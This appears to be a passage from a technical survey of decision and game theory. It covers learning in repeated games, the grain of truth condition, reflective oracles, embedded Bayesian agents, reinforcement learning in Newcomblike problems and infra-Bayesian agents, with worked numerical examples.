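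When participants thought about everyone else, or about a person they weren't playing with, they tended to expect others to choose as they had. When they thought about their actual partner, they tended to report beliefs that justified the choice they had already made. These biases conflict when a player wants to pick a different box from her partner. She may say that most people chose the same box as she did, but that her partner chose another.

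The question therefore affects how rational people seem. Depending on how Bauer and Wolff asked about beliefs after the choice, between 50% and 72% of choices were best responses to the stated beliefs. They think 50% is too low because participants exaggerated how similar others were to them, and 72% is too high because participants fitted their beliefs to their choices. When they asked about the partner before the choice or at the same time, the figure was 57%, which they think is close to the truth.

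These results weaken the evidence for magical thinking. The models in which Ann's choice changes her expectation of Bob's concern her actual partner, and Bauer and Wolff found no tendency to expect similarity from actual partners. But their games weren't prisoner's dilemmas, and people may reason differently when both would gain from making the same choice.

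## Learning agents whose environment responds to their strategy

A player who meets the same opponent many times can learn how the opponent behaves. The world parameter is then the opponent's whole strategy. A Bayesian learner starts with a prior over the opponent's possible strategies, updates it after each round and chooses the best response to her current beliefs.

A learning agent's prior has to allow for opponents who are also modelling her. In the game Matching Pennies, Ann and Bob each choose heads or tails. Ann wins if the choices match, and Bob wins if they differ. Suppose Ann believes that Bob tosses the same coin, of unknown bias, in every round, so she picks whichever side he has chosen more often so far, or heads if there is a tie. If Bob works this out, he can always pick the opposite side. His choices then alternate between tails and heads, and Ann loses every round while growing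 increasingly confident that his coin is fair and that she will win half the time. More data won't help her, because her prior gives no probability to an opponent who predicts her.

### The grain of truth condition

Kalai and Lehrer (1993) proved in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* that players in an infinitely repeated game eventually predict one another accurately if their initial beliefs are compatible with the strategies they actually use. The simplest way to ensure compatibility is the *grain of truth* condition, under which each player gives the others' true strategies some positive probability, however small. If the players also know their own payoffs and always best respond to their beliefs, their play eventually resembles an approximate Nash equilibrium.

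A tiny probability is enough because it limits how often a player can be badly wrong. Suppose Ann gives probability 1/1000 to Bob's true strategy, and that this strategy doesn't randomise. She must give a probability of at least 1/1000 to the whole sequence of choices he will make, however long it is. That probability is the product of the probabilities she gives his actual choice in each round. Each time she gives his choice a probability of 1/2 or less, the product at least halves, and ten halvings would take it below 1/1000. She can therefore predict this badly in at most nine rounds, even if the game never ends.

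The condition is easy to meet if the players consider only a narrow range of strategies. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) recounts Kalai and Lehrer's example of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each strategy either cooperates until a set round and defects from then on, or has no set round and keeps cooperating. In both cases, it defects forever once the other player has defected. After the first defection, Ann expects Bob to keep defecting, so she should defect too. Before that, she only has to decide when, if ever, to defect first. If she is sure that Bob will cooperate through round 10, and cares enough about later rounds, she cooperates through round 9 and defects in round 10. Whatever her prior, her best response is also a strategy of this kind, so Bob's prior already includes it.

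The grain of truth condition can fail when priors cover a broad class of strategies. Suppose Ann's prior gives positive probability to every strategy that a computer program could carry out. In each round of Matching Pennies, she picks the side she thinks Bob is more likely to pick. If a program could carry out her strategy, Bob could use a program that runs hers and picks the opposite side. Ann's prior includes Bob's program, so she would eventually predict it correctly and start winning, but it beats her in every round. This contradiction means no program can carry out her strategy. If Bob's prior covers only strategies that programs can carry out, it therefore gives hers zero probability, which violates the condition.

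The same thing happens in *Solomonoff induction*, a general method of prediction that uses every program as a hypothesis and favours the simpler ones. No program can carry out the method itself, because some of the hypotheses may run forever without giving an answer.

### How reflective oracles stop the regress

Ann and Bob can't solve the problem by running each other's programs, because each program would wait for the other to finish. More computing power doesn't help. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano point out in *Reflective Oracles* (2015) that even a machine that can tell whether any ordinary program will stop can't, in general, predict another machine with the same ability.

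They propose a different imaginary device. A *reflective oracle* $O$ answers questions about programs that can themselves consult the oracle. Each question names a program $M$ that outputs 0 or 1, and a probability $p$. The oracle must follow two rules:

$$P(M=1)>p\ \Rightarrow\ O(M,p)=1,\qquad P(M=1)<p\ \Rightarrow\ O(M,p)=0.$$

A program can estimate another program's probabilities to any desired accuracy by questioning the oracle repeatedly, but the oracle may answer at random when the probability is exactly equal to the threshold $p$.

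Letting the oracle give either answer when the probability is exactly 1/2 handles programs that do the opposite of what it predicts. Suppose $M$ queries the oracle on whether $M$ will output 1 with probability above 1/2, then outputs the opposite of the answer. If the oracle always answered 1, $M$ would always output 0, and if it always answered 0, $M$ would always output 1, so the oracle would be wrong in both cases. It must therefore answer 1 with probability 1/2. $M$ then outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, so either answer is allowed.

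An agent can choose between acts 1 and 0 with a single question. Let $u(1)$ and $u(0)$ be the expected utilities of the acts, scaled to lie between 0 and 1 and calculated from a model of the world that includes the other agents. The agent writes a program $E$ that outputs 1 with probability

$$\frac{u(1)-u(0)+1}{2}.$$

This is above 1/2 exactly when act 1 is better. The agent queries the oracle on $(E,\tfrac12)$ and performs the act the oracle returns. $E$ refers to the other agents' programs, which refer back to $E$, but this loop is harmless because each agent consults the oracle only once.

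In Matching Pennies, let act 1 be heads, and suppose Ann picks heads with probability $a$ and Bob with probability $b$. Ann's program outputs 1 with probability $b$, and Bob's with probability $1-a$. If $b$ were above 1/2, Ann would always pick heads, so Bob would always pick tails and $b$ would be 0. If $b$ were below 1/2, Ann would always pick tails, so Bob would always pick heads and $b$ would be 1. So $b$ must be 1/2, and by similar reasoning $a$ must be 1/2 too.

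Fallenstein and her colleagues proved that the agents' choices form a Nash equilibrium exactly when the oracle follows its rules on the questions they ask. They also used a fixed-point theorem to prove that a reflective oracle exists. Game theorists usually start with a list of players, but here an agent needs only a model of the world that includes other agents as ordinary parts.

However, all the agents have to use the same oracle. Any Nash equilibrium of a game is consistent with some reflective oracle, so the oracle also determines which equilibrium the agents play. In the stag hunt described earlier, Ann might use an oracle under which both players hunt the stag, while Bob uses one under which both hunt hares. Each would then mispredict the other, and Ann would get 0.

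### A class that contains its own best responses

Fallenstein and colleagues consider games played once, while Wyeth and colleagues use reflective oracles to satisfy the grain of truth condition in games that go on forever. They fix one oracle and consider every strategy that a program can carry out with access to coin tosses and this oracle. This class includes all computable strategies.

The oracle also handles programs that may never stop. Suppose a program outputs heads with probability 0.3 and tails with probability 0.5, and otherwise runs forever. The oracle assigns heads a probability between 0.3 and 0.5, and tails the rest. Every program therefore corresponds to a proper strategy, and a program can go through them all and compute a weighted average of their strategies. This average belongs to the class and can serve as a player's prior.

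The best response to such a prior also belongs to the class. A program can estimate the value of each act to any accuracy, but it can't settle an exact tie from estimates alone. As in the single-round case, it can find a best act by asking the oracle one question, which the oracle answers at random if the acts are tied.

When players with these priors repeatedly play a game whose rules they know, their play eventually comes close to an approximate Nash equilibrium, in which nobody could gain more than a small amount $\varepsilon$ by switching strategies. In Matching Pennies, players who care mainly about the current round end up choosing each side about half the time. This is surprising because a Bayesian player always has a best response that doesn't randomise.

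Wyeth and colleagues have a second result for players who don't know the game and may not even know that other players exist. A Bayesian player might never discover a good strategy because trying it seems too dangerous. The players instead use *Thompson sampling*. They draw one hypothesis at random according to their current beliefs, follow the best strategy under that hypothesis for a while, and then draw again. In any computable game, the probability that a player's strategy is within $\varepsilon$ of a best response tends to 1.

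These strategies are *limit-computable*. A computer can produce a series of approximations that converge to the right answer, but it may never be able to calculate how close they are.

The results rely on each player's environment being independent of her own strategy. If it weren't, the environment would change with each response she considered, so she couldn't look for a best response to it. Wyeth and colleagues prove this independence with the cancellation described earlier. Her strategy contributes the same factor to every history that matches what she has seen and done, so the factor cancels. The proof again holds the other players' strategies fixed, so they may respond to her acts but not directly to her strategy.

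Earlier researchers had proved that several versions of the grain of truth problem have no solution. John Nachbar listed four properties that no class of strategies can have together in a wide range of repeated games. One is that for every randomising strategy, the class contains a deterministic strategy that always picks an act to which the randomising one gives a substantial probability. The class of Wyeth and colleagues lacks this property. It includes a strategy that, in round $t$, uses the oracle to find out what program $t$ on a list of programs would do, and then does the opposite. No deterministic strategy in the class can match it in every round, because each one is on the list.

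Another impossibility proof adds a small random amount to each payoff. Exact ties then have probability zero, so rational players never randomise, and in Matching Pennies they can't learn to predict each other. Wyeth and colleagues answer that their framework doesn't allow payoffs to vary by arbitrary real numbers, and that the oracle has enough control over the players' beliefs to make two acts exactly equal in value. This reply is valid, but it shows how heavily the framework depends on the oracle. Wyeth and colleagues find it hard to justify the assumption that all players use the same oracle, though they suggest that it may be reasonable for members of a common culture.

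### Agents that also predict themselves

Wyeth and colleagues apply their results to Self-AIXI, an agent that Elliot Catt and others proposed in 2023. Self-AIXI predicts its own later acts from its past behaviour and chooses the current act that would be best if it behaved as predicted from then on. This avoids a computationally demanding search through possible plans. The agent's own strategy has to be among those it considers possible, and Wyeth and colleagues used reflective oracles to construct a class of strategies that meets this condition.

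*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) extends self-prediction with an *embedded Bayesian agent*, which has a prior over *universes*. Each universe describes both the agent's behaviour and its environment, so the agent's own actions are evidence about which universe it is in, and therefore about other agents.

For example, suppose Ann gives equal probability to two universes. In the first, she and Bob each cooperate with probability 0.9, and in the second, each cooperates with probability 0.1. Their choices are independent within each universe. If she cooperates, the probability of the first universe rises to 0.9, so she expects Bob to cooperate with probability

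$$0.9\times0.9+0.1\times0.1=0.82.$$

Suppose an agent expects Bob to cooperate with probability 0.82 if she cooperates and 0.18 if she defects. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 0, 1, 3 and 4, cooperating is then worth 2.46 to her and defecting 1.54, so she cooperates. If she left her own behaviour out of her model, she would expect Bob to cooperate with probability 0.5 either way. She would then defect, because defecting would be worth 2.5 and cooperating 1.5.

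Meulemans and colleagues measure similarity between agents by *mutual information*, which is how much one agent's behaviour reveals about the other's. Here it is 0.32 bits. It would be zero if the agents chose independently, and 1 bit if they always chose the same act and both acts were equally likely. Agents may be similar because they share an origin, like organisms that share genes or AI systems built from the same model, or because they found the same solution to a problem.

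The reason to cooperate can disappear as Ann learns. If earlier rounds have made her 99.9% sure of the first universe, defecting lowers Bob's probability of cooperating only from 0.900 to 0.893, so she should defect. The reason to cooperate lasts longer if she considers universes in which a single program controls both players. Meulemans and colleagues use a Solomonoff prior, which roughly halves a universe's probability for each extra bit in its shortest description. Suppose Ann and Bob have always cooperated and she is considering defecting. A universe in which a shared program now makes both of them defect might take ten fewer bits to describe than one in which separate programs make only her defect. The shared-program universe is then 1,024 times as probable, so she expects Bob to defect if she does.

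The framework adds two solution concepts, which draw partly on Spohn's dependency equilibria:

- In a *subjective embedded equilibrium*, each agent's strategy is a best response to its own beliefs about the universe, including its beliefs about how similar the others are.
- In an *embedded equilibrium*, each agent's strategy is a best response given how similar the agents really are.

Meulemans and colleagues proved that embedded Bayesian agents approach a subjective embedded equilibrium if they meet the grain of truth condition, which here has to cover the whole universe, including the agent itself. They use reflective oracles to construct agents that meet this condition. As in a consistent evidential equilibrium, an agent in a subjective embedded equilibrium can still be wrong about acts it doesn't perform.

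The agents reason like evidential decision theorists, and Meulemans and colleagues argue that this is rational for an agent that is part of the world it predicts. A causal decision theorist could accept the same prior over universes and still defect. The simplicity prior explains why an agent might expect others to resemble it, which the theories of social projection and magical thinking assumed, but it doesn't determine how the agent should act on that expectation.

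### When rewards depend on the strategy

In some environments, the outcome of an act depends on how likely the agent was to choose it. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a company testing self-driving cars. If each car randomly picks a careful or an aggressive style every morning, other drivers can't tell which it has picked, so they treat it the same either way. Careful driving may then look better because it causes fewer accidents. But once people know that the cars are always careful, they cut in front of them, which makes journeys longer and removes some of the safety benefit.

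Bell and colleagues study reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards by trial and error. A *value-based* learner estimates the reward from each act and increasingly chooses the act with the highest estimate, while still trying the others occasionally. In their version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor knows the agent's strategy but not what it will do on a particular occasion. If the agent takes only the opaque box with probability $p$, the predictor fills that box with probability $p$. The opaque box gives a reward of 10 when full, and taking both boxes always adds 5. Taking only the opaque box therefore gives an average reward of $10p$, and taking both gives $10p+5$.

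| Probability of taking one box | Average reward from one box | Average reward from two boxes | Average reward from the strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 15 | 10 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 14 | 9.5 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 10 | 7.5 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 6 | 5.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

A learner that starts with a 0.9 probability of taking one box finds that two boxes pay 5 more, so it takes two boxes more often. This lowers the rewards from both acts, but two boxes still pay 5 more. The learner keeps shifting, as the table shows, until it nearly always takes two boxes and earns about 5, half of what it could have earned by always taking one.

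Bell and colleagues proved that if such a learner's strategy converges, it converges to a ratifiable one, in which every act it uses is best given that strategy. The proof assumes that the learner eventually chooses only acts with the highest estimates, and that its estimates become accurate if its strategy converges. If the strategy converged to one that used an inferior act, the learner would eventually estimate that another act was better and switch, so the strategy would not have converged. Standard learning methods meet the accuracy condition if rewards change continuously with the strategy and the learner keeps trying every act.

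If the learner stops trying some acts, a weaker result holds: all the acts it still uses must have the same average reward. A learner that happened to stop taking both boxes early on could therefore keep taking only one. In games, similar learning methods can converge only to a Nash equilibrium.

A ratifiable strategy always exists when rewards and the effects of acts vary continuously with the strategy, but the learner may not reach it. In Death in Damascus with no travel cost, survival is worth 10 and Death knows the traveller's strategy. The only ratifiable strategy is to choose each city with probability 1/2, which earns 5 on average. A common type of learner picks the act with the highest estimated reward, except in a small and shrinking share of trials, when it picks at random. Death is almost certain to be in the city the learner currently favours, so the learner's average reward falls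 towards zero.

Other learners choose acts about equally often when their estimated values are similar, and increasingly favour the acts with higher estimates over time. Bell and colleagues tested one on a version of Death in Damascus in which meeting Death in Aleppo gives a reward of 5 instead of 0. If the traveller goes to Aleppo with probability $q$, the expected reward is $10-5q$ for going and $10q$ for staying. These are equal at $q=2/3$, which is the ratifiable choice and also the best strategy. The learner reliably found this strategy if it became selective slowly enough.

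Bell and colleagues also constructed a problem with three acts in which this type of learner never settles. The only ratifiable strategy uses all three equally, but a learner that gets close to it tends to move away again. Learners also played rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who copied their probabilities, scoring 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −10 for a loss. The learners kept switching between the three options in increasingly long cycles. Bell and colleagues suspect that these learners never converge but haven't proved it.

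If the predictor accurately forecasts each individual act, as in the original problem, and the agent can't randomise unpredictably, taking one box pays more on average, and the same kind of learner does so. A modeller therefore has to know whether the environment responds to the strategy or to something that varies with each act.

One remedy is to learn the value of whole strategies. A learner that tried each row of the table for long enough would find that always taking one box is best. Bell and colleagues cite earlier work showing that learners of this kind converge to the strategy that is best, by evidential standards, among those they consider. However, there are far more strategies than acts, and the learner has to wait for the environment to respond to each strategy it tries.

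In *Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning*, Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues consider environments that can simulate the agent and respond to what it would do in hypothetical situations. An agent in such an environment may need to consider what it would do in situations that never arise, as in Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes.

### Using a set of distributions instead of one prior

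The grain of truth condition is hard to meet outside mathematics, because the real world contains systems at least as complex as the agent. Vanessa Kosoy and a co-author introduced *infra-Bayesianism* in 2020 as a theory for agents whose hypotheses don't include the truth. Such an agent can keep a set of probability distributions without assigning probabilities to them, which economists call *Knightian* uncertainty, and choose the strategy with the highest worst-case expected utility.

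Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built the first working version of an infra-Bayesian learner. Each hypothesis in its set consists of a probability distribution $\mu$, a weight $\lambda$ and an offset $b$. If $f$ is the utility of each possible history under a strategy, the agent values the strategy at

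$$\min_{(\lambda,\mu,b)}\big(\lambda E_\mu[f]+b\big).$$

The offset keeps the agent from abandoning good plans when it learns something. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two fields a farmer will keep. The first already has a crop worth 10 in a wet year and nothing in a dry one. In the second, she could plant potatoes, worth 4 in any year, or millet, worth 8 in a dry year and nothing in a wet one. She has no idea how likely a dry year is.

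Before the toss, planning to plant millet is worth 5 if the year is wet and 4 if it is dry, so its worst case is 4. Planning to plant potatoes is worth 7 or 2, so its worst case is 2. Millet is the better plan because it does well when the first field does badly. But if the coin gives the farmer the second field and she considers only that field, the worst case is 0 for millet and 4 for potatoes, so she switches to potatoes. An infra-Bayesian farmer keeps the value of the outcome the coin ruled out as an offset, which is 5 for a wet year and 0 for a dry one. She adds this to the second field's value, weighted by 1/2 in both cases. Her comparison is then the same as before the toss, and she plants millet.

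Aryal and colleagues first checked that an agent with a single hypothesis behaves exactly like a Bayesian one. In four problems with two slot machines, both agents made the same choices and had the same *regret*, the shortfall from the best possible strategy.

In each round of another test, an unknown process set each machine's chance of paying 1, between 0.3 and 0.7 for the first machine and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the second. The infra-Bayesian agent always played the second, which guaranteed it an average of at least 0.4. Each comparison agent was certain of one extreme combination of chances, so some chose the first machine. These agents are a weak baseline, because a Bayesian with a uniform prior would also have chosen the second machine.

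In the most informative test, one machine paid 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent didn't know which was which. In a *risky* world, the better-paying machine also had a small chance of costing 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent didn't assign a probability to the world being risky, while the Bayesian agents started with a probability of either 99% or 1%. One Bayesian agent was "greedy" and always chose the machine with the highest expected reward, and the other used Thompson sampling.

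| Worlds that were risky | Agent | Initial probability of a risky world | Median regret | Catastrophe rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 99% | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 1% | 609.6 | 65% |
| 99% | Thompson sampling | 99% | 28.8 | 7.5% |
| 99% | Thompson sampling | 1% | 595.2 | 64.5% |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 39.6 | 0% |
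| 1% | Greedy Bayesian | 1% | 0.4 | 1.5% |
| 1% | Thompson sampling | 1% | 1.6 | 1.5% |

The infra-Bayesian agent did as well as a greedy Bayesian with the right prior, and far better than one with a badly wrong prior. In mostly safe worlds, its caution led to a regret of 39.6, equivalent to about 99 plays of the worse machine, since the better machine paid 0.4 more per play. The agent also needed to know what kind of danger to guard against, because it would have had no reason to avoid the trap if its set had contained only safe worlds.

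Aryal and colleagues also tested the agent on Newcomb's problem. The transparent box held 1, and the opaque box held 10 if the predictor expected one-boxing and 0 otherwise. With a predictor of accuracy $\alpha$, always taking one box is worth $10\alpha$ and always taking two is worth $11-10\alpha$, so taking one box is better when $\alpha$ is above 0.55. The agent chose correctly on both sides of this threshold.

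This success doesn't depend on having a set of distributions. Aryal and colleagues had the agent compare whole strategies using probabilities that varied with the strategy, and any agent that did the same calculation would have made the same choices. They also gave the agent the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn. The experiment therefore doesn't test whether an infra-Bayesian agent can discover that its environment responds to its strategy.

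The program handles only problems with finitely many outcomes, few hypotheses and no lasting effects from one round to the next. Its guarantee also allows regret to grow in proportion to the number of rounds, so the agent might keep losing the same amount per round however long it plays.
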